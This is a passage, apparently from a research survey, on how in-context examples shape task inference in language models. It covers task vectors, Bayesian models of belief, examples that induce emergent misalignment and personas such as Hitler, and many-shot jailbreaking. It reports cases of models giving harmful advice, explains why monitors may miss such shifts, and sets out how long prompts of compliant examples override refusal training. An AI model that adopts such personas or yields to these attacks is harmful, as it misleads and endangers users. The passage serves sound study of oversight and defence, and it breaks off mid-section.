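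The apparent conflict with Davidson's result comes largely from how each group chose its heads. Davidson's group ranked heads by causal effect, while Yang and colleagues chose heads with readable outputs. Their criterion was fairly loose, requiring only that at least one of a head's top ten words match a prepared list on at least 10% of the prompts. The heads they found recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so in some cases most of the mechanism lies elsewhere. A model can apparently have a shared, nameable representation of a task alongside others that depend on the form of the prompt.

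Comparing words is therefore more promising than comparing raw vectors. An overseer could check whether the instruction and the examples produce the same description, at least when the task has a simple name. No single word identifies a rule such as "1 for films, 0 for restaurants", and Yang's group did not establish whether the method extends to such tasks. The relevant heads are also spread across several layers, so a monitor of only one layer would miss some of them.

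### Several tasks at once

Comparing *the* inferred task with the instruction also assumes that there is only one. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *EVERYTHING EVERYWHERE ALL AT ONCE*, mixed demonstrations of several tasks in random order, with 20 examples of each. In one prompt, the tasks were to give the sum of two numbers in digits, in English, in French or in Spanish. For the query "91 + 83", Llama 3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11. An even split would have been 0.25 each, so the model had a favourite but had not settled on it. The researchers call this *task superposition* and describe it, as a simplification, with a weighted sum:

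$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The film and restaurant reviews show why this matters. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.7 to the praise rule and 0.3 to the film rule, and that under either rule it produces the label the rule requires 95% of the time. For "The ramen was superb", the praise rule requires 1 and the film rule requires 0, so the probability of 1 is

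$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.68$$

For "A moving film, beautifully acted", both rules require 1, and the probability of answering 1 is 0.95. If the system always picks the most probable token, it answers 1 for both reviews and appears to follow the praise rule. If it samples from the probabilities, it answers 0 for the ramen review in about a third of runs.

The weights here are invented, and each review fits both rules, whereas each of Xiong's examples demonstrates a particular task. Yang's group tested something closer to the reviews by giving the model "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", where the second pair could link a product to its maker or to its country. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Compared with prompts containing clearer pairs, prompts with this pair activated the lexical task heads for "maker" less and those for "country" more.

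Superposition also appears in the activations. In Llama 3 8B, task vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, at least in a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate those tasks, and their location tracked the proportions of the mix. Patching in a weighted average of two task vectors made the model divide its probability between the two tasks. Compared with a real mixture of examples, though, patching produced more irrelevant answers, and the probabilities followed the weights less closely.

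Models can behave this way without seeing mixed prompts in training. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on prompts that each contained a single task, such as copying the second character of a string or copying the sixth. Given an even mix of those two tasks, the model divided its probability about equally between the two answers. Within the Qwen 1.5 family, larger models matched the proportions in the prompt more closely.

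A monitor would do better to report a weight for each candidate task than to report only the most likely one. In the reviews example, reporting only the most likely task would discard the 0.3, which the overseer needs to know about before the ramen review arrives. The timing of the reading also matters, because Xiong and colleagues found that once the model has written its first token, it tends to continue with a single task. A later reading may therefore show no sign of an alternative.

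### A task vector as one blended example

Even when the examples demonstrate a single task, one vector may not hold all of it. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector works like one demonstration, made by blending the originals. Let the columns of $X$ and $Y$ be the example inputs and outputs, and let $\beta$ hold the blending weights. The blended example is then $(X\beta, Y\beta)$. In their simplified transformer, the rule that the model can learn from it is the matrix

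$$W = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^{\top}$$

This matrix has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of the vector $Y\beta$. It therefore cannot, in general, swap two vectors. If $W$ turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$, both are multiples of $Y\beta$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, and $W$ can only copy $x$ or negate it.

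The theory therefore predicts that task vectors will fail on two-way tasks, such as changing each letter to the opposite case. Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama 7B with ten examples per prompt. Using a task vector, the model capitalised letters with 91% accuracy and lower-cased them with 99%. On the two-way task, prompting with examples scored 100%, but the task vector scored 55%, usually producing the right letter but often in the wrong case. On converting between singular and plural in both directions, examples scored 76% and the vector 51%. The two exceptions, both of which the theory allows, were copying (98% with the vector) and antonyms (73%, against 83% with examples), which the researchers treat as a kind of negation.

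Some of the other two-way tasks are weaker tests because the model also struggled when the prompt included examples, reaching only 52% on present and past tense, for instance. The proof also doesn't apply literally to real models. A rank-one matrix couldn't capitalise 26 different letters either, yet the model did so easily with the vector. Wang and colleagues provide independent evidence for the blending. They inserted their weighted sums of single-example vectors into prompts without examples and recovered most of the effect of the full function vector.

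When the model changes the case of every letter correctly, it must be using information that the single vector lacks. A monitor that reads only this vector might detect that the task involves letter case but miss that it converts both uppercase to lowercase and lowercase to uppercase.

### Tasks spread over layers and positions

Other tasks have parts that the model represents at different times. Li and colleagues gave Gemma 3 models examples in which each word of the query needed a different operation. The task vector at the colon before the answer captured only the first operation. Representations of the later operations formed at the commas inside the answer, just before the model needed them. Patching the commas alone did not fully restore these later operations. A monitor that checks only the end of the prompt would detect the first part of such a task but miss the rest.

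Layers can divide a task in a similar way. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tests models on two-step tasks, blocking their access to the examples from a chosen layer onward. Models tend to give the result of the first step when the block starts at an early layer, and increasingly give the final answer as it starts later. If the task were to find an antonym and then translate it, a probe at a middle layer might therefore detect "antonym" and miss "translate".

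In October 2026, Xiong and colleagues (led by a different Xiong from the superposition study) tried to capture the whole effect of the examples. Their *task operators* start from an exact identity for each attention head at each position:

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u$ is the head's output with the examples present, and $u'$ is what the output would be if the head gave no attention to them. The number $w$ is the share of attention that does not go to the examples, and $b$ is the examples' contribution to the output. If a head gives 40% of its attention to the examples, $w$ is 0.6. The researchers average $w$ and $b$ over several prompts and apply the averages to new queries without examples. Since $w$ multiplies an output that depends on the query, the effect changes with the query, whereas a task vector adds or inserts the same numbers every time.

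They compared operators with earlier methods on eight tasks, from translation to mathematics problems. Three were algorithmic: converting to uppercase, reversing a sequence and removing duplicates. Without examples, both models in this table scored zero on all three.

| Model and task | With 8 examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Uppercase | 100% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
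| Qwen3-8B, Reverse | 67% | 9% | 21% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B, Deduplicate | 77% | 9% | 57% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Uppercase | 100% | 88% | 51% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Reverse | 48% | 6% | 6% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Deduplicate | 38% | 2% | 2% | 28% |

The earlier methods work on Uppercase but mostly fail on Reverse and Deduplicate, though the function vector does reasonably well on Deduplicate in Qwen3-8B. The comparison is somewhat uneven because an operator acts at every layer and position. The researchers therefore restricted the operator in Qwen3-4B to the fixed template tokens around the query. Uppercase stayed at 100%, but Reverse fell from 39% to 8% and Deduplicate from 17% to 9%. Reverse depended more on the positions of the query's content, and Deduplicate more on the positions of the answer.

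A monitor at a well-chosen layer and template position could therefore plausibly capture most of the relevant activity for Uppercase, but for Deduplicate, part of that activity doesn't exist until the model starts writing. However, a monitor only has to identify the task, which may take much less information than making another run perform it. The classifier from Li's group identified the task at almost every position, though it had only 14 tasks to choose from and was trained on labelled examples of each.

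## When examples overcome default behaviour and how far the change spreads

Some tasks, unlike naming capitals or capitalising letters, conflict with what a model learned in training. A chat model asked "Would you say that you do whatever it takes to get what you want?" will normally answer "No". But it may well answer "Yes" if the prompt first gives several dozen similar questions, each followed by the answer a ruthless person would give. Anyone supervising the model would want to know how many examples it takes to change the answer, and whether other behaviour changes too.

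### Examples as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe the switch as a change of belief. On their account, training leaves a model with many latent concepts (general patterns of behaviour, such as a personality) and a prior probability for each. The examples in a prompt are evidence about which concept applies. "Belief" here means only a probability that accounts for the model's outputs.

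Let $c$ be the concept that the examples illustrate, $c'$ everything other than $c$, and $x$ the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the odds on $c$ once the model has processed the prompt:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the prior log odds, $b$, which is well below zero for behaviour that training has suppressed. The second term measures how much better $c$ explains the examples than $c'$ does.

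To work out the second term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that a concept loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for each example it gets wrong. If all $N$ examples fit the ruthless persona, that persona gets none wrong and its opposite gets all $N$ wrong, so the evidence should grow in proportion to $N$. But work on many-shot jailbreaking found that in real models each further example adds less than the one before, following a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply the evidence by a discount, $N^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This gives $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\gamma$ sets how much the examples count.

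The theory also covers activation steering, in which researchers add a vector for a concept, multiplied by a chosen strength $m$, to the activations at one layer. They compute the vector by taking the average activation for answers that fit the persona and subtracting the average for answers that don't. If the model represents the concept as a direction, steering shifts the log odds by $a \cdot m$ whatever the prompt contains, just as a different prior would. Adding the three parts gives

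$$\log o(c \mid x) = a \cdot m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

and the probability of the behaviour is the sigmoid of the log odds:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sigma(\log o) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\log o}}$$

(One intermediate formula in the paper has minus signs inside the sigmoid. With the usual definition of $\sigma$, that would make every example lower the probability, which contradicts the final model.)

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero. Solving for $N$ gives the crossover point:

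$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

### A crossover in numbers

With invented values of $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $b = -8$, and no steering, the log odds are $-8 + \sqrt{N}$ and the crossover is at $8^2 = 64$ examples. If a second model had more safety training and started from $b = -10$, its crossover would be at $10^2 = 100$ examples.

| Examples | Log odds, b = −8 | Probability | Log odds, b = −10 | Probability |
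|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.0003 | −10 | 0.00005 |
| 16 | −4 | 0.02 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 36 | −2 | 0.12 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.50 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 144 | 4 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.88 |

How often a behaviour appears in a model's outputs is a poor guide to how close the model is to switching, because most of the early change in log odds happens where the sigmoid is flat and the probability barely changes. A tester who stopped at 16 examples would see the behaviour in 2% of the first model's answers and might reasonably call it rare, even though the log odds are already halfway to the crossover. By 144 examples, the behaviour appears 98% of the time.

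The extra safety training moved the crossover from 64 to 100 examples but didn't remove it. If $\gamma$ is positive and $\alpha$ is less than 1, some number of examples brings the log odds to zero for any finite $b$. With $b = -100$ that number is 10,000, which may be more than the model's context window can hold, so a low enough prior could protect a model in practice. To remove the crossover, training would have to reduce $\gamma$ to zero, so that examples of the behaviour no longer counted as evidence for it.

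Steering works on the same scale. If $a = 1$, steering against the concept with $m = -2$ has the same effect as lowering $b$ from −8 to −10.

### How well the formula fits real models

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model couldn't match the persona by agreeing with everything. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering strength, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated the tests in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

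After $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ were fitted, the formula's predictions correlated with held-out data at 0.98 in Llama, 0.98 in Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma. For the crossover points alone, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97.

These numbers are impressive, but the held-out data came from other steering strengths, and the fit already used results for every number of examples. The test therefore shows that examples and steering combine as the formula predicts, but not that someone could measure a model at 8 examples and predict a crossover at 80, which is what a safety team would most like to do. The formula also describes averages over many random prompts better than it describes single prompts, and it fails under strong steering, when answers drift towards chance. In at least one model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

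The main experiments used small models and only two concepts at a time, a persona and its absence. The formula did equally well on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B (a correlation of 0.98), which adopted the personas after only a few examples. The correlation fell to 0.87 on personas that models already resemble, such as an interest in science. It was 0.96 on a sentiment task with three labels whose meanings the researchers had swapped, where the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas. Even that task involves only two concepts, the usual meanings and the swapped ones.

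If the formula describes more than the outputs, something inside the model should track the belief. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for it in small transformers trained on sequences from known random sources, such as a set of biased dice. Midway through the network, the activations were close to a weighted average of the sources' task vectors, with weights that approximately matched the probabilities Bayes' rule assigns to each source. For sources not in the training data, the models relied on a nearly separate set of directions, which developed only when the training sources were diverse enough. This resembles the earlier distinction between recognising a known task and learning a new one.

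Yan and colleagues also report that, in Bigelow's persona setting, the corresponding weights in an instruction-tuned language model rise with the evidence much as a Bayesian probability would. If this holds more widely, reading the activations might reveal the movement from −8 to −4 over the first 16 examples, which a tester would miss. It won't hold for every kind of task, because when the hidden task was a long pattern of nested brackets, the models' activations contained no such compact summary.

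### What safety training changes

A behaviour can disappear from a model's normal outputs for two reasons. The model may have become unlikely to choose the behaviour, or it may no longer know how to produce it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, use a related formula to separate the two. With two competing tasks, the probability of a correct next example after $n$ examples works out as a weighted average:

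$$p_n = w_n P^+ + (1 - w_n)\,P^-, \qquad w_n = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}}$$

Here $w_n$ is the model's belief in the demonstrated task, $\rho^+$ is the prior probability of that task and $\rho^-$ that of the alternative. $P^+$ is the probability of a correct example if the model is doing the demonstrated task, $P^-$ is the same probability if it is doing the alternative, and $K$ says how much each example counts. The log odds of the demonstrated task are then

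$$\log \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + Kn \log \frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

This is Bigelow's formula without steering and without the discount ($\alpha = 0$), so every example counts equally. In the invented example above, setting $\alpha$ to 0 would move the predicted crossover from 64 examples to 8.

As $n$ grows, $p_n$ approaches $P^+$. Training that lowers only $\rho^+$ therefore delays the behaviour, which returns in full with enough examples. If training lowers $P^+$, more examples can't raise $p_n$ above the new limit.

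Arora and colleagues first tried this on small models they trained from scratch on five artificial sources of text. They then fine-tuned the models on one source and checked how readily examples brought back the other four. Modest fine-tuning changed the models' priors a lot but their knowledge of the suppressed sources much less. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. DPO, a preference-training method, affected more of the models' knowledge, but it also damaged their knowledge of the favoured source.

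They also fitted the formula to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, using reasoning questions, persona questions and harmful requests. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning had mostly lowered the prior on the unsafe behaviours, making them less likely at the outset, but with enough examples the model's estimated belief in them still rose close to its maximum. This is one comparison with a 2024 model, and developers have since had time to train specifically against long prompts of harmful examples.

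Neither formula proves that language models carry out Bayesian inference. On real models, Arora's formula had an average error of 0.163, against 0.160 to 0.168 for three alternatives, one of them a logistic curve with no Bayesian derivation. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula did better on the artificial data when Arora and colleagues fitted each curve to its first 5% and predicted the rest, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best. They conclude that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with what models do.

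### Which concept gains belief

Both formulas set one concept against everything else, but real examples usually fit several concepts at once. A prompt full of reckless financial advice fits a narrow concept, in which the assistant is reckless about money, and a broad one, in which it is reckless about everything. Suppose that each example is ten times as likely under either of these as under the normal assistant. Ignoring the discount, six examples would change some invented starting probabilities as follows:

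| Concept | Before the examples | After six examples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal assistant | 0.9996 | 0.002 |
| Reckless about money | 0.0003 | 0.748 |
| Reckless about everything | 0.0001 | 0.249 |

The narrow concept starts three times as probable as the broad one and stays that way, because every example fits both equally well. The model will now give reckless advice on almost every financial question and on about a quarter of the questions that have nothing to do with money. As with the film and restaurant reviews, more examples of the same kind won't change that proportion, but adding examples of sound medical advice to the prompt would.

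Whether a few narrow examples change a model's wider behaviour depends on the priors it learned in training. Nobody can calculate those priors in advance, so researchers have to test whether the behaviour changes.

### Narrow examples and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This surprising result is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) asked whether examples in a prompt could have the same effect without any training.

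Narrow examples in the prompt caused models from four families (Gemini, Kimi K2, Grok and Qwen) to give misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of answers to such questions were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. The effect appeared with as few as two examples. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and explicit reasoning before the answer did not reliably prevent the effect.

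Afonin and colleagues suggest that the examples create a conflict between a model's safety objectives and its tendency to follow the context. To test this, they told models to prioritise one or the other. Misalignment fell when models were told to prioritise safety and rose when they were told to prioritise the context. This fits the hypothesis but is a weak test of it, because almost any theory predicts that a model will behave more safely when told to. In Bigelow's terms, the instruction might simply shift $b$.

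Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that "context" covers several different things. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight pieces of bad advice on risky investments or extreme sports. The same advice appeared either as earlier questions and answers for the model to continue or as excerpts from documents for it to consult. The model then answered 64 other questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

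The rate of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher with demonstrations than with documents for finance, and 31.6 points higher for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. Some of the 64 questions involve money or physical risk, which could inflate the result, so the researchers also looked at the 35 that don't. On those, the rates with demonstrations were still 28.6% for finance and 31.4% for sports. When asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model given demonstrations recommended cutting off the person's social support. Given the same advice as documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community. People who graded a sample of answers without knowing which prompts produced them found a similar gap.

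Misalignment apparently requires both harmful content and some sign that the model should continue in the same way. The question-and-answer format alone was not responsible, since it had no effect when labels presented the pairs as negative examples or as someone else's answers. When the harmful advice was in documents instead, an explicit request to continue in the same manner raised misalignment from 0% to 68%. The same kind of request had no effect when the documents contained sound advice.

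A Bayesian account can accommodate this. Either a careful or a reckless assistant might be given a document containing bad advice, so the document is weak evidence about which of them the model should be. A record of the assistant's own bad answers is much stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues reach a similar view without using probabilities, writing that the prompt makes harmful behaviour "locally normative". They also acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would predict most of the same results.

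### Models that did not change

Liu and colleagues ran the comparison on other models and often found no effect. When the examples were false beliefs, Grok 4.1 showed a clear effect and Kimi K2.5 a weaker one. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. A set of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

This seems to conflict with Afonin's finding that the effect appears in four model families, including Qwen. The two groups used different model versions and different prompts, either of which could explain the disagreement. The results do rule out the claim that a few harmful examples misalign language models in general, but they don't show why some models resist. A resistant model may have a lower prior on the broad concept, in which case more examples might still overcome it, or its training may have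 stopped it from treating such examples as evidence. The open models' results at 128 examples suggest the second explanation for those models, but incoherent answers make the comparison difficult.

One result from Gemini also conflicts with the simple sigmoid. In Bigelow's formula, more examples of the same kind can only raise the probability. But with financial examples, the effect was strongest at two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts, because the model refused more often. My guess is that a long run of harmful answers may also be evidence for a third concept, in which someone is trying to manipulate the assistant.

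Models also differ in which parts of a prompt they treat as behaviour to continue. This matters for agents, whose prompts contain the output of search engines and other tools. Liu and colleagues placed the same harmful text either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in tool outputs, and asked the model to continue the pattern. Gemini continued it about equally in both cases. Grok's misalignment rate was 35% for finance and 19% for sports when the text was in its own turns, but at most 2% when it was in tool outputs.

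A written instruction can counteract the effect. The researchers added a system message telling the model to treat the enclosed text as untrusted evidence, and tested it on requests to continue that had produced misalignment rates of 40% to 56%. Misaligned answers fell to zero out of 105 in each of the four combinations of topic and request. The researchers did not test requests that an attacker had optimised against the system message, so this defence is promising but not yet dependable.

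### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

The change can spread even when the examples are harmless. Fine-tuning on harmless facts can alter a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, which researchers call weird generalisation. Berczi, Kim and colleagues reproduced this with prompts in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers containing biographical details about Adolf Hitler, each innocuous and insufficient on its own to identify him. Then they asked the model for its name, birthplace and parents, and separately asked it unrelated questions on topics such as gender roles and what it would do as ruler of the world.

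The model identified itself as Hitler about half the time after roughly six facts, and this rate rose along the sigmoid in Bigelow's formula. Its alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from 91 to 74, so the five were unusually sensitive. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity almost as readily, but its alignment score fell less.

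Berczi and colleagues explain this by proposing that a broad concept can account for many different facts at once. Many people were born in Austria near the German border, but very few also fit five other facts. The persona therefore becomes more likely relative to every other explanation as the facts accumulate, and the model adopts the persona's opinions, which were not in any of the facts.

The effect also depended on the training data. It appeared to varying degrees with American presidents and the Terminator, but lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no change with up to 90 examples. In earlier experiments, fine-tuning on each of these three lists had changed models' wider behaviour. Berczi and colleagues suggest that prompts can bring out a persona only if training data describe it often and coherently. This is plausible, although they proposed it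 after seeing which lists failed.

Another experiment mixed the biographical facts with ordinary assistant answers and put formatting tags around only the facts. The model then claimed to be Hitler on nearly all tagged questions and answered more like a normal assistant on untagged ones. Moving the tags to the assistant answers reversed the pattern. An overseer who tested the first model with only untagged questions could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

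Examples can also partly restore default behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts and then filled the prompt with normal assistant answers, the model recovered 68% of its lost alignment after two rounds of training, but only 14% after five. Each round of fine-tuning seems to have moved the prior further, leaving more for the examples to undo.

### A persona or just similar questions

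Explanations based on personas may claim too much. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment after fine-tuning is ordinary generalisation to similar prompts. They measured how far the activations for each of 822 user prompts, taken from the model before fine-tuning, were from the average activation for the harmful training prompts. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best-performing layer for each model.

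They then gave four models eight examples of openly evil answers, with no fine-tuning. Harmfulness rose with distance, with an average correlation of +0.43, whereas it had fallen with distance after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues conclude from this difference that fine-tuning on narrow data is fundamentally different from giving a model an evil persona through its prompt.

This comparison can't show how the effects of narrow in-context examples spread, because the eight answers were evil across a range of subjects and so demonstrated the broad concept directly. The researchers also appear to have measured distance from their insecure-code fine-tuning data, which is unrelated to the eight answers. A fairer test would use narrow in-context examples and measure distance from those.

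Liu's results offer a rough substitute. Removing the questions about money and physical risk barely changed Gemini's rate of misalignment, which should have fallen considerably if misalignment were spreading only to similar questions. That looks more like a general change of character than a local one, although two questions on different topics can still produce similar activations.

### Acting a part

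A model that takes on a character may still be only acting. A reader who tried to replicate the Hitler experiment reported that Llama 3.3 70B often commented that the questions seemed to build a profile of someone. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that personas from prompts are "largely role-play".

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for a difference in the activations. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, then induced historical personas in Llama 3.3 70B by several methods, including putting up to 32 biographical facts in the prompt. They used the probes to score statements that are false today but the person would have believed. For Charles Darwin, one such statement was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

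Facts in the prompt changed the model's answers but hardly changed the probes' truth scores. The persona's false beliefs scored a little higher than comparable falsehoods that the person would have rejected, but still far below the true statements. Fine-tuning for emergent misalignment had a much larger effect, moving false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities 28% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. The fine-tuned model also maintained its false claims 56% of the time when challenged.

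The comparison is indirect because the study used examples only to induce personas of historical figures, and the misaligned models it probed had all been fine-tuned. The probes may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds, not just to whether the model treats it as true. Still, the results fit the idea that examples select a role without changing the model's knowledge, which would help explain why a single system message could restore Gemini's normal behaviour.

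Whether the model is playing a role makes no difference to a user who follows its reckless advice, but it affects which oversight tools are likely to work. A probe for truth could easily miss an in-context persona that already shapes every answer, so a monitor would need to detect the persona itself.

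## Many-shot jailbreaking

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker tries to override this training by filling a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with such requests, then asking the real question. The method resembles the persona experiments in the previous section, but the examples go against the model's training, and there can be hundreds of them. Prompts that long became possible during 2023, when the maximum prompt length grew from that of an essay to that of several novels.

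The founding study, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), mainly tested Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. The tests were requests for harmful help, yes-or-no questions that reveal a malign personality, and harmless questions that a jailbroken model answers with an insult. Five examples in the prompt had no effect, while 256 consistently produced the unwanted behaviour. On the requests for harmful help, the success rate was still rising at the longest prompts tested, nearly 70,000 tokens. Around 128 examples were enough to make GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B adopt the malign personality too.

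### The power law

As the last section explained, counting harmful answers reveals little while a model still refuses almost every time. Anil and colleagues therefore prepared harmful responses in advance and measured the probability that the model gave to them. As the number of examples $n$ grew, this probability followed a simple law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful response} \mid n \text{ examples})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

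- $P$ is the probability of the prepared response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many requests. A lower value on the left means a more effective attack.
- $C$ sets the height of the curve. With one example, the value is $C + K$.
- $\alpha$ sets how fast the curve falls as examples accumulate. It is a different quantity from the $\alpha$ in Bigelow's formula, which discounts evidence.
- $K$ is the floor that the curve approaches however many examples the prompt contains.

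With invented values of $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the left-hand side halves each time the number of examples quadruples. It is 4 after four examples, 1 after 64 and 0.5 after 256, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.02, 0.37 and 0.61.

The law describes the probability of one exact response, not the rate of harmful answers. The two are close when the response is just "Yes" or "No". The prepared insults were longer, and their left-hand side stayed at around 100 or more. The exact wording therefore remained extremely unlikely even when the attack was working, since a model can insult someone in its own words.

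Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six sets of ordinary questions, including logic, trivia and common sense. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as in-context learning in general. If so, it could be difficult to remove the vulnerability without damaging a useful ability. Their results on model size also suggest shared mechanisms. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on many tasks, so they learned faster from both harmless and harmful examples.

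The shape of the curve is by itself fairly weak evidence of which mechanism a model uses, because the researchers also analysed two simplified mechanisms based on induction heads, and both produced power laws. Later work by Yin and Steinhardt also suggests that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning a task from examples.

### What alignment training changes

The formula gives developers two rather different ways to make an attack harder. They can raise $C$, so that the model starts further from complying, or they can reduce $\alpha$, so that each example moves it less. (Raising the floor $K$ would also work.) The invented values above show how much the choice matters. Suppose an attacker needs the left-hand side to fall to 1:

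| Model | C | α | K | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
| Higher starting point | 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 256 |
| Slower learning | 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 4,096 |
| Higher floor | 8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | no number is enough |

Ordinary alignment training gave Claude 2.0 only the higher starting point. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both made harmful responses less likely in prompts without examples, but neither reduced the exponent or noticeably shifted $K$. Longer prompts could still overcome the training, much as the crossover $N^*$ in the last section moved but didn't disappear.

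The researchers then trained directly against the attack by fine-tuning a model to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten harmful examples. They tested it on prompts with up to 30. The starting point rose again, but the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts gave the same result in a smaller version of Claude 2.0.

A further test, in which the examples in the prompt showed *harmless* answers, helps explain this. The fine-tuned model gained nothing from these examples, presumably because it already answered that way. The training had changed the model's default answer but not how readily it learned a different one from the prompt.

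### Which task the examples convey

A prompt full of compliant answers fits several tasks. The model might infer that it should comply with requests on one topic, or with all requests. Anil and colleagues tested how far the compliance extends by asking for help with deception after showing the model examples on other topics.

Examples from every category except deception produced harmful answers about deception about as well as examples on deception itself, but examples from discrimination alone failed to. The pattern held for most of the categories tested. A separate part of the team, using its own code and the public benchmark HarmBench, also found that the diversity of the examples mattered.

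Task inference explains this. Examples about discrimination can't favour the broad rule over the narrow one, just as the reckless financial advice in the last section couldn't. Examples on many topics fit a narrow rule only if it covers all of those topics but excludes deception, which would be an odd rule for a model to learn in training. Varied examples therefore shift the weight to "comply with everything", a task that no example states and that covers topics none of them mention.

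Similarity could also explain some of this effect. A broad collection is more likely to contain an example similar to the final request, so a model that only extends compliance to similar requests would show the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need sets of examples that are equally similar to the final request but cover different numbers of topics.

The finding has also not replicated everywhere. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks*, found no consistent advantage for mixed topics in open Llama and Qwen models. They suggest this may be because they took their examples from public datasets, while Anil's team used newly generated text. The finding also seems to conflict with the last section, where narrow examples about money changed Gemini's answers on unrelated subjects. The difference may be that those questions were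 harmless, so the examples didn't have to overcome a refusal.

### An unchanged request drifts

If examples change the task a model infers, they should also change its activations for the final request, even when the request's wording stays the same. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

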